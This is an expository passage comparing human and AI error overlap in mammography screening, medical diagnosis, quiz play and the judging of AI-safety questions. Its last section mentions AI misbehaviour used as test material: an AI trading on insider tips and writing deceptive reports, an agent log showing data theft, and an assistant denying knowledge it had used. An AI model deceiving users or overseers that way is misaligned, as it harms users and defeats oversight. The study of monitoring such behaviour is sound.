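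*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added data on cancers that came to light after screening. There were 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women with the aid and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was its aim. It did not establish a reduction, because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

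Sensitivity was significantly higher with the aid (80.5%) than without it (73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity rose more, from 60% to 71.1%, for women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumours are harder to see (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). This suggests that the aid does not fail in every type of case that radiologists find difficult. But breast density is a crude measure of difficulty, because dense breasts contain both obvious and faint tumours.

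About 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women were found at screening or in the following two years with the aid, and 6.8 without it. Since the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with similar numbers. The group without the aid therefore probably had about one more cancer per 1,000 women that went undetected throughout this period. Some of these may be slow-growing tumours that the next screening will find, and others might never have caused harm. If they count as misses, the sensitivity of ordinary screening was lower than 73.8%.

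The figures for the aided group leave out cancers that both the aid and the radiologists missed, unless the cancers caused symptoms within two years. The overall rate for those that did cause symptoms combines cancers with low and high scores, although the misses have different explanations. A low-scored cancer may have had only one reader, while a high-scored one had two readers and the aid's help.

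Kristina Lång of the MASAI team said in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that they are running the same aid on the examinations of the women who had ordinary screening. The radiologists who read those examinations never saw the aid's scores, so the results should show how often the radiologists and the aid miss the same cancers. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible at screening.

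### Cancers that the aid and radiologists both miss

The retrospective study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one.

| Cancers given the top score | Version 1.7 (used in MASAI) | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |

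The update halved the aid's failures on cancers that radiologists had found, but did not change its results on interval cancers. Such an improvement raises an aid's average accuracy without making it more useful to radiologists.

A rough calculation assumes that one cancer in four is an interval cancer, as in ordinary screening in MASAI, and counts any score below 10 as a failure of the aid. The aid's overall failure rate then falls from 23.4% to 18.8%, but the share of cancers that both the aid and screening miss stays at about 14%. The covariance between the aid's failures and screening's misses rises from 0.079 to 0.092, because the aid's remaining failures are more concentrated on the cancers that radiologists miss.

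These figures are very close to those from the UK trial of mammography prompts two decades earlier. The aid in that trial missed 10% of the cancers that screening had found and 55% of the interval cancers, while Transpara version 1.7 fails on 13% and 55%. In the UK trial, the covariance between the aid's failures and those of unaided readers was 0.081.

The comparison is unfair to the newer aid, because the interval cancers it was tested on were probably harder to detect. The UK trial used only interval cancers that an expert panel had classed as missed, but many interval cancers show no sign on the earlier films, and some may not have existed when those films were taken. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed the screening films of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers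 and found visible signs of cancer in only 37 (31%).

If that proportion is typical, a top score for 45% of interval cancers is a good result. Only about 12% of all examinations in MASAI received that score, so chance does not explain most of the result. The aid may be responding to signs that people do not recognise, which would make it more useful than its failure rate suggests. But a high score does not guarantee that the aid has located the tumour, and a radiologist who sees nothing suspicious may still decide not to recall the patient.

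The same uncertainty makes the covariance hard to interpret. A tumour that neither radiologists nor any algorithm could find adds to their shared failures but not to the number of cancers a better aid would catch. The useful comparison is between the aid's failure rate on interval cancers that were visible at screening and its failure rate on the cancers radiologists found.

Average accuracy is little help in choosing between modern aids. The study of the two versions of Transpara reports an AUC of 0.928 for the newer one and cites AUCs of 0.921 to 0.928 for three other algorithms tested on Norwegian screening data. It suggests that accuracy may have reached a plateau and that the remaining problem is how best to combine the aid with radiologists.

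### Examinations labelled "normal"

The German study has more information about what happens when radiologists see a reassuring label. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software that displayed the aid's output, so the study was not a randomised trial. An examination counted as aided if at least one of its two radiologists used the software, and in 59% of aided examinations only one did.

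Examinations with a "normal" tag were more likely to be in the aided group. They contain few cancers, so a simple comparison would underestimate the detection rate with the aid. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this and for differences between the pairs of radiologists. After adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with the aid and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with the aid (37.4 per 1,000) than without it (38.3).

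The safety net helped radiologists find 204 of the 1,679 cancers detected in the aided group. In these cases, a radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious and then accepted the aid's suggestion to reconsider. This is good evidence of diversity, though some of the 204 cancers might have been found without the safety net. The second radiologist might have noticed some of them, and radiologists who know there is a safety net may pass doubtful examinations more readily.

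Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the aid had tagged as normal, compared with 30 seconds on examinations without a tag and 99 seconds on those where the safety net was involved. The shorter time does not establish that the tag made them less careful, because an examination with nothing suspicious on it is quicker to read anyway. The researchers could not measure reading times in the group without the aid, so they could not compare how long radiologists spend on the same kind of examination when they see no tag.

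The number of cancers found is a more direct test. The aid also processed the unaided group's examinations without showing the radiologists its output, so the two groups can be compared.

| Examinations the aid classed as normal | Tag visible to at least one radiologist | Tag not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
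| Cancers found, per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists found cancer a little over half as often in these examinations when the tag was visible. We would expect this if the tag reassured them too much. But with so few cancers, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time. The groups also had different mixes of radiologists and clinics, which the figures in the table do not adjust for.

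The recall rates don't fit the explanation either. If the tag had led radiologists to dismiss these examinations, they would have recalled fewer of the women, but they recalled slightly more. The evidence therefore justifies investigating the tag's effect, but it does not show that the tag caused anyone to miss a cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the aid, and the recall rate 15% lower. These results make the tag look very safe, since leaving those examinations unread would have meant missing only 20 cancers.

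However, the calculation can only count cancers that a radiologist found despite the tag. In the unaided group, the aid had classed 25 of the 1,202 cancers that radiologists found, or 2.1%, as normal. Its failure rate on the cancers they missed could be much higher, as it was for Transpara, but the detection rate leaves those cancers out. The paper on AI as a third reader reports that the German programme detected only about 70–72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, although two radiologists read every examination.

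A table of all the cancers, sorted by whether the radiologists and the aid each succeeded or failed, would have four cells. The German study fills in three. The fourth, for cancers on which both failed, is missing, and the covariance cannot be calculated without it. Assuming that the radiologists and the aid fail independently would give an estimate for that cell, but it would also assume that the covariance is zero.

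### An aid that made people's errors less alike

If everyone uses the same aid, they might all start making its mistakes, and a second reader would then offer less protection. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this at a hospital in China and found the opposite, at least when people used the aid while making their decisions.

In the first of two experiments, 336 medical trainees with no experience of radiological diagnosis attended a lecture and a short workshop, then judged whether 30 CT scans showed lung cancer. Half the scans showed cancers confirmed by tissue examination, and the other half came from patients who had stayed healthy for three years. The researchers randomly assigned the trainees to have an aid during the workshop, the task, both or neither. The aid classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

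To measure how alike the trainees' errors were, He and colleagues counted, for each scan a trainee got wrong, how many of the 83 others in the same group also got it wrong. This number falls automatically as people become more accurate, so the next table also compares it with the number expected if the errors were spread evenly over the scans.

| When trainees had the aid | Accuracy | Others making the same error | Expected if evenly spread | Ratio |
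|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 47.1 | 26.7 | 1.8 |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 41.3 | 24.1 | 1.7 |
| Task only | 75.5% | 25.7 | 20.3 | 1.3 |
| Both | 81.3% | 21.2 | 15.5 | 1.4 |

When trainees had the aid during the task, their errors overlapped far less than before, even after allowing for the improvement in accuracy. The researchers also simulated committees of three trainees who decided by majority vote. Without the aid, the committees were right 70.5% of the time, 5.1 percentage points below the rate expected if their members had erred independently. With the aid during the task, they were right 82.6% of the time, and the shortfall was 2.3 points.

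The trainees did not follow the aid blindly, so their errors did not become more alike. Those who had the aid only during the task disagreed with it 67% of the time when it was wrong and 23% of the time when it was right. They therefore failed on 33% of scans when the aid was wrong and 23% when it was right, which gives a dependence index of 0.10 in the sequential model, compared with 0.47 for readers in the UK mammography trial. The trainees' errors became more varied, plausibly because most unaided trainees failed on the same hard scans and the aid corrected some trainees but not others.

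This is good evidence that sharing an aid does not always make people fail alike. The researchers compared the trainees' errors only with one another, so the result does not show that the aid and its users fail on different cases. A low dependence index does not show this either, because the trainees it describes had already seen the aid's output.

Trainees who had the aid only during the task were more accurate overall than those who never had it, but they missed more cancers (29% compared with 21%). Their overall accuracy was higher because they wrongly diagnosed cancer in about 20% of healthy patients instead of 43%. Trainees who had the aid in both the workshop and the task did not miss significantly more or fewer cancers than those who never had it.

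When trainees used the aid only in the workshop, they became more accurate individually, but the committees' shortfall grew from 5.1 to 6.4 points. He and colleagues suggest that trainees approached the scans more uniformly because they had learned from the same AI-annotated examples.

In a second experiment, with 240 other trainees, one group had the aid for the first 15 scans and then worked without it. They kept their gain in accuracy, getting 87.7% of the remaining 15 scans right, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had the aid. Fewer of them made the same errors, but their errors were about as concentrated on particular scans as those of the unaided group. The overlap was about 1.9 times what an even spread would give, compared with 1.8 for the unaided group.

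## Users of language models when errors fall on easy or hard tasks

The sequential model treats people's dependence on an aid as fixed, but people change how much they rely on an aid as they watch it succeed and fail. Adjusting reliance well is hard with a language model, a system that produces text, code or diagrams in response to written instructions. People use the same language model for many tasks, and how difficult they find a task is a poor guide to whether the model will fail at it. It may summarise long documents well but miscount the letters in a word. Researchers call this unevenness the *jagged frontier*.

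People who judge a language model by its failures on easy tasks may stop using it for difficult ones where it would help, though an experiment in which people could see every failure found no clear evidence of this. Others may keep relying on the model for difficult tasks because they don't notice its failures there. Studies of quiz teams and doctors suggest that this over-reliance is the more serious problem.

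### Bids for the use of an AI tool

In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found that failures on easy tasks undermined trust in an older kind of aid that helped people detect targets. Participants whose aid had failed on easy trials disagreed with it more often on difficult trials. They also did worse overall than participants whose aid failed only on difficult trials.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether people react the same way to a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They recruited 577 US adults and preregistered their hypotheses.

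Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. For each one, they saw a sketch of the intended diagram and a hypothetical person's instruction, predicted whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. They earned $0.10 for each correct prediction. The researchers randomly varied whether the tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, and whether those were the simplest or the most complex. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a complication such as a fork. The diagrams appeared in rough order of difficulty, ascending or descending, to make the pattern of failures easier to see.

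Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams, this time writing the instructions themselves. Each success earned $0.50. Participants entered the most they would pay for an attempt, and the computer drew a price at random. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant paid the price and used the tool. Otherwise they paid nothing and could not earn the reward.

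This procedure, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, encourages honest bids because the bid does not affect the price. Bidding too high could mean paying more than the attempt is worth, and bidding too low could mean missing a good price. Someone who expects to succeed with probability q should value an attempt at $0.50 × q if risk doesn't bother them, so a bid of $0.25 implies an expected success rate of about 50%. Participants did not see the results of their attempts until the end, so they could not learn from them while bidding.

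| What the researchers expected | What they found | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| More errors lead to lower bids | Average bids of $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five | Yes |
| Errors on easy tasks lower bids more than errors on hard tasks | $0.23 after easy errors, $0.25 after hard ones (p = 0.16) | No |
| Difficulty matters more when there are several errors | A gap of $0.02 after one error and $0.01 after three or five (p = 0.73) | No |
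| Easy errors lower bids at least as much as two extra hard errors | Three easy errors against five hard ones, p = 0.016; one against three, p = 0.050 | In part |

Participants' bids varied only weakly with the tool's record. Average bids imply an expected success rate of only 54% among participants who saw the tool succeed 90% of the time, and 42% among those who saw it succeed 50% of the time. Participants may have doubted their own ability to write instructions, and cautious people would bid less whatever they had seen.

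In the test of the second hypothesis, the estimated effect of difficulty was about $0.01, and the data are compatible with effects from roughly −$0.01 to $0.03, so difficulty may still matter. The top of that range is as large as the effect of two extra errors. Anthis and colleagues planned the sample to detect an effect of about $0.05, and they can reasonably rule out an effect of that size.

The partial support for the fourth hypothesis is weaker evidence than it seems. The test required bids after three easy errors to be less than $0.05 above bids after five hard ones. But two extra errors lowered bids by only $0.02 or $0.03 in this experiment, so the groups would probably have been that close even if difficulty made no difference.

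There were some signs that people react to easy errors. Participants also rated how useful they expected AI to be, both before and after the tasks, and the change differed significantly between the easy-error and hard-error groups (p = 0.036). In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues found that among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones. This analysis included only some of the participants in two of the six conditions, yet its standard error is about as small as that of the comparison of all 577 participants. This suggests that the analysis may have counted each bid as independent evidence, which would make the result look too certain.

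Anthis and colleagues suggest that people accept an unusual pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. A calculator's abilities are very different from a person's, but people rely on it because they know what it can do. In the experiment, failures on the simplest diagrams formed as clear a pattern as failures on the most complex ones. The researchers expect reliance to fall more when people can't easily detect the pattern.

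The hypotheses concern average bids over all eight new diagrams, and an average could hide a change in where people rely on the tool. Someone who saw the tool fail on complex diagrams might have bid less for those and more for simple ones, leaving the average unchanged. In the sequential model, this would lower the covariance term, because the user would rely on the tool less where it fails. The bids also measure willingness to use a tool before seeing its output, while Madhavan and colleagues measured agreement with output people had already seen.

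### Errors that users don't notice

Every failure in the bidding experiment was easy to see, because participants could compare the diagram with the sketch. In ordinary use, people notice an error only if they know enough to recognise it or if something goes wrong later. They will usually notice a larger share of the errors on tasks they find easy than on tasks they find hard.

Suppose someone gives a language model 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. The numbers in this example are invented.

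| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 5 | 30 |
| Errors the user notices and corrects | 4 | 6 |
| Errors the user accepts | 1 | 24 |
| Failure rate the user sees | 4% | 6% |
| True failure rate | 5% | 30% |

To this user, the model seems almost as reliable on hard tasks as on easy ones, although it fails six times as often on the hard ones. If the user decides how much to rely on the model based on the errors they see, they will have little reason to be more careful with hard tasks. A developer who fixed every error on easy tasks would remove 4 of the 10 errors the user sees but only 1 of the 25 they accept.

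If the user never changes a correct answer to a wrong one, r(x) is 0 and the dependence index is the share of errors the user accepts, which is 0.2 for easy tasks and 0.8 for hard ones. The user accepts 25 errors in 200 tasks, a failure rate of 0.125. Multiplying the average error rate by the average dependence index gives only 0.175 × 0.5 = 0.0875, and the covariance term adds the remaining 0.0375.

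Users can rely too much on a model for tasks where they miss most of its errors, even if they don't mind easy errors more than hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found that bids fall as people see more errors, which is enough to cause this overreliance. The outcome should be better if users soon find out which answers were wrong, as people did in a study of quiz teams.

### Quiz teams with AI teammates

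For *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI systems. The systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind the best models of 2026. The systems' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%.

For one type of question, the human players first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. This shows what they would have answered without the aid, although committing to an answer first may make people less willing to change it.

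Trivia experts wrote the questions to expose the weaknesses of both people and AI, and the researchers then classified them by how often people and AI got them right.

| Class | Definition | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harder for people | AI more accurate by over 20 percentage points | 45% |
| Harder for AI | People more accurate by over 20 points | 11% |
| Hard for both | Both below 40% accuracy | 18% |
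| Balanced | All other questions | 26% |

Working with AI teammates raised accuracy from 42.8% for the players' first answers to 81.7% for the final answers. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time, and always picking the more accurate of the two AI answers with hindsight would have been right 77.6% of the time. Because so few questions were harder for AI, the players had more to gain from its knowledge than to lose from its mistakes.

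Gor and colleagues define *over-reliance* as giving up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer, and *under-reliance* as keeping a wrong answer when an AI teammate had the right one. They report rates of 1.7% for over-reliance and 3.9% for under-reliance. These rates are approximate, because they are based on 666 and 998 answers, which add up to more than the 1,440 answers the researchers say the teams gave.

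The low rate of over-reliance also depends on which cases it includes. In 604 of the 666 cases, at least one AI teammate had given the same correct answer as the players, so the players had support for keeping it. In the other 62, neither AI teammate had given the correct answer, and teams gave it up 12.9% of the time. The 12.9% rate is a better guide to how people respond when an aid is wrong.

Players under-relied on AI mainly when an AI teammate made the same mistake they did. When one AI teammate repeated their wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams kept the wrong answer in 64.5% of 31 cases, compared with 2.0% of cases when neither repeated it. Errors that people and AI share are therefore especially hard to correct, because each seems to confirm the other. With a single AI teammate, the players in those 31 cases might not have seen the right answer at all.

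The teams relied most on AI when they were least able to check it. About half the time, they had no answer or were unsure of the one they had, and in 96.3% of these cases they adopted an AI answer. The AI was right in 73.4% of these cases, so deferring was sensible, but it left teams with little protection when the AI was wrong. Teams that were unsure of a correct answer gave it up 8.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% for confident teams, although the figure for unsure teams is based on only 34 cases. When teams had a wrong answer, confident teams were more likely to reject the right one from the AI, doing so 16.9% of the time compared with 1.1% for unsure teams.

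With practice, teams relied on their AI teammates more appropriately on difficult questions. When the AI teammates disagreed and one was right, teams chose the right answer 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. The improvement was greatest on the hardest questions, which suggests that people can learn where an aid fails on difficult tasks. But quiz players presumably find out soon after each question whether they scored, whereas someone who asks a language model for medical or legal advice may never find out that it was wrong.

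A second type of question let AI teammates answer on their own unless the players muted them. When one question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, an AI teammate answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the players immediately asked to mute the AI. Such a quick reaction was unusual, as teams made 73% of their muting decisions later than would have been best. Muting still earned eight of the nine teams more points on average than leaving the AI active would have. Teams also adjusted their reliance to the kind of question, muting more on topics such as music and spatial reasoning, where the AI did worse.

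The teams were less good at judging explanations. The presence of quotation marks was among the best predictors of which explanation players would choose, but it was only weakly related to whether the answer was right. An explanation that showed an understanding of the question, as rated by another language model, was a better sign of a correct answer. Players also gained little from the confidence scores. When they used these to choose between conflicting answers, they were right only about half the time.

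### Planted errors in advice to doctors

In the quiz, the AI systems made their own mistakes, often on questions that people also found hard. Experimenters can separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of difficulty by planting errors, so that some participants get wrong advice on the same cases where others get correct advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors were offered recommendations without errors, while the other half were offered a set in which three of the six contained deliberate errors.

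Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given some wrong advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages understate the effect of each error, because half of the second group's advice was correct. If those doctors did as well as the first group on the three cases with correct advice, their leading diagnosis was right only about 62% of the time on the other three, which would make the dependence index about 0.29. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

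The trial had no group without advice, so it cannot show how much of the difference is harm from wrong advice and how much is benefit from correct advice. It therefore does not establish automation bias, because the doctors may have done no worse than they would have without ChatGPT.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to make errors easier to notice. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw two warnings, which were ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was an average of ratings from three language models from different families. Doctors who saw the warnings scored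 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The second warning could lower reliance on the advice specifically when it is wrong. But it may work less well outside the experiment. The researchers had planted the errors, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. When a language model fails because a case is hard, other models may fail on it too and rate the wrong advice highly.

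Experience partly protects people from being misled by planted errors. The clearest figures come from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. In it, 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when suggestion was correct | Right when suggestion was wrong | Difference |
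|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups did almost equally well with correct suggestions, so a test using only correct ones would have missed most of the difference between them. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which breast-imaging trainees judged written cases with risk estimates from a language model. More advanced training was also strongly protective in this simulation (odds ratio 0.09), but the analysis included only 20 trainees.

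Because researchers choose where to plant the errors in these trials, they can estimate how much doctors depend on a model, but they cannot estimate the covariance term.

### Doctors and a model's own errors

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a model without altering its errors. Their aid, CORA, searches medical texts and gives an answer with citations. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer. They also judged whether each citation supported that answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. Their accuracy on the questions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

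The counts that Chanda and colleagues report are detailed enough to compare error rates when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctors wrong alone | Doctors wrong with CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 26.6% | 10.4% |
| Wrong | 92 | 47.8% | 66.3% |

Doctors working alone were wrong almost twice as often on the questions CORA got wrong as on those it got right, so doctors and CORA tended to err on the same questions. With CORA, the dependence index was 0.56. The gap was already 0.21 when doctors worked alone, so the remaining 0.35 was their response to CORA's answers. This is much larger than the 0.04 in the UK mammography trial, probably because CORA proposes an answer, while the mammography software only marks places to look.

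Correct answers from CORA reduced doctors' errors by 16 percentage points, and wrong ones increased them by 18. If those effects stayed the same, CORA would prevent more errors than it caused as long as it was wrong on less than about 47% of decisions. It was wrong on 12.5%. The estimate could be too favourable, because some doctors might have corrected their answers on a second look without CORA's help.

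Doctors were much more likely to accept CORA's wrong answers when a citation seemed to support them. When a doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Apparent support helped when the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right. Doctors then adopted the correct answer 76.9% of the time with apparent support and 34.0% of the time without it.

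A citation that seems to support a wrong answer makes the error harder to notice, which could explain why doctors so often accepted these answers. But the researchers did not assign citations at random. Doctors who found an answer convincing for other reasons may have judged its citations more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately.

In a randomised study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no advice. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but neither increase was statistically significant.

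Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors. However, the step-by-step advice was also more accurate. It gave the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases, against 15 for the advice with little or no explanation. If the two kinds of advice were otherwise right on the same cases, the extra correct diagnosis could account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point difference between those groups.

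## People and language models judging AI safety questions together

AI developers need people to judge, for example, whether a system's answer is true, its plan is dangerous or its message is deceptive. This gets harder as the output gets longer and more complex, so developers increasingly use language models as judges too. A second judge helps only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the first.

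In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published a large comparison of people and language models on questions related to AI safety. The two were about equally accurate and made partly different mistakes, so picking the right judge for each question would have raised accuracy considerably. They tried two ways of assisting people and many rules for choosing between the person's answer and the model's, but on average these produced almost none of that gain.

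### The questions and the judges

The study used 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some are about whether an AI assistant's last message is deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse a task as unsafe. Others are about which of two replies a user preferred, or test factual knowledge and reasoning.

The researchers wanted questions that both people and models often get wrong, because a second judge adds little if the first is nearly perfect. They looked for datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, and rejected one about hidden flaws in programs because the model scored 95.8%. The results therefore come from unusually hard questions.

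The 416 human raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Three raters answered each question without help, and three more answered it with each kind of assistance. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the committee's answer. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, neither of which was among the strongest available when the paper appeared. Each model answered each question five times, and its most common answer counted.

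### How far the errors overlap

The paper gives each judge's accuracy and the share of questions that only one of them got right. The other figures in this table can be calculated from those.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Unaided committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Both judges were wrong on 22.0% of questions, so a perfect chooser, which always picks a right answer if either judge has one, would be right on 78.0%, a gain of 12.7 points over Sonnet. If the judges' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.375 × 0.347 = 13.0% of questions, and the perfect chooser would gain 21.7 points. The difference between the observed and independent rates, 0.090, is the covariance of the judges' errors. It is close to the 0.081 for unaided readers and the aid in the UK mammography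 trial.

Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations of the two judges' errors gives their *correlation*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always fail together. On the 3,163 questions reserved for testing, the correlation was 0.41 between people and either model, and 0.60 between the two models. A perfect chooser, who picks the right answer whenever either judge gives it, would be right on 78.1% of these questions when choosing between people and Gemini, 79.1% between people and Sonnet, and 74.9% between the two models. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate overall.

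The perfect chooser's score overstates what a real system could achieve, because some right answers are lucky guesses. About half the questions have only two possible answers, and on those a coin toss would correct half of Sonnet's errors. The committee corrected only 36.7% of Sonnet's errors across all questions. If every question had two answers, a perfect chooser between Sonnet and a coin would score 82.7%, but nobody could build one, because there is no way to tell when the coin is right. Random guessing also lowers the correlation, so the gap between 0.41 and 0.60 does not necessarily mean that people know things the models don't.

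Mistakes in the answer keys have the opposite effect. The researchers required keys to be at least 90% accurate, so up to 10% could be wrong. If the key is wrong and both judges give the correct answer, the researchers count this as a shared error. Shi and colleagues found one probable case in a log of an AI agent's actions. The log contained the data theft that the model described, so the raters who seemed to have been misled by the model into calling the agent suspicious were probably right.

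### Where the errors differ most

The next table covers the test questions. The correlations follow from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Dataset | People right | Sonnet right | Only people right | Only Sonnet right | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness (58 questions) | 38% | 84% | 7% | 53% | −0.1 |
| Suspicious actions by AI agents (106) | 61% | 69% | 16% | 24% | 0.1 |
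| Preferred replies (412) | 46% | 53% | 17% | 24% | 0.2 |
| Facts that need a web search (240) | 80% | 81% | 10% | 11% | 0.3 |
| Reasoning (238) | 40% | 49% | 11% | 21% | 0.4 |
| Deceptive messages (371) | 47% | 47% | 15% | 15% | 0.4 |
| Cultural knowledge (1,227) | 71% | 73% | 11% | 13% | 0.4 |
| Unsafe robot tasks (511) | 85% | 78% | 10% | 4% | 0.6 |

People's and Sonnet's errors overlapped least on bias and fairness, but people could add little there because Sonnet was much more accurate. People could add more on deception and suspicious actions, where they were right and Sonnet was wrong on about 15% of all the questions. On unsafe robot tasks, people were more accurate than Sonnet, but the two sets of errors overlapped most. Differences in difficulty between the datasets account for only about a fifth of the overall covariance between the errors, so most of the overlap comes from questions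 within the same dataset.

Some of the disagreements seem to reflect how cautious each judge was. One set of reports came from an AI system that had traded shares after receiving insider tips. People correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, while Sonnet correctly judged only two that people called deceptive. But Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that people missed. With one type of robot task, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have carried out, but they also refused 15 safe ones that Sonnet correctly accepted. These differences are useful, but a developer might get some of the same benefit by adjusting how readily the model flags a problem.

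### What assistance did to people's errors

In the first kind of assistance, Sonnet proposed up to three answers with a short argument for each, and the rater chose one. Raters saw the answers in random order and without Sonnet's confidence in them, so that they would be less likely to simply pick its top answer. In the second kind, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

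| Committee's accuracy | All questions | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 37% |
| With Sonnet's suggested answers | 61.7% | 84% | 21% |
| Alone, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36% |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 89% | 22% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. With Sonnet's suggestions, the dependence index rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and the correlation between people's errors and Sonnet's rose from 0.39 to 0.62. Assisted people's errors were therefore about as similar to Sonnet's as Gemini's were. The perfect chooser's score fell from 78.0% to 72.5%, so assistance removed much of the benefit of asking people.

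Committees with Sonnet's suggestions did 7.3 points better on questions Sonnet got right and 16.1 points worse on questions it got wrong. At those rates, the suggestions would improve overall accuracy only if Sonnet failed on less than about 31% of questions, and it failed on 34.7%.

These comparisons do not prove that the assistance caused the changes. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study and cannot show that they assigned people to conditions at random. They also classified questions by the answers each model gave on its own, which sometimes differed from its advice. On the factual questions, for example, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting, which may be why Sonnet's suggestions lowered people's accuracy on those questions by 26.3 points. On bias and fairness, where people were weak, both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more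 than 30 points.

Showing people several answers did not make them much better at rejecting a wrong one. When Sonnet's main suggestion was wrong but another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deceptive messages and 16% on questions about preferred replies. In one case, an AI assistant had given an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet's main suggestion was that the second statement was truthful, and two of the three assisted raters agreed, even though the list also included the correct reading.

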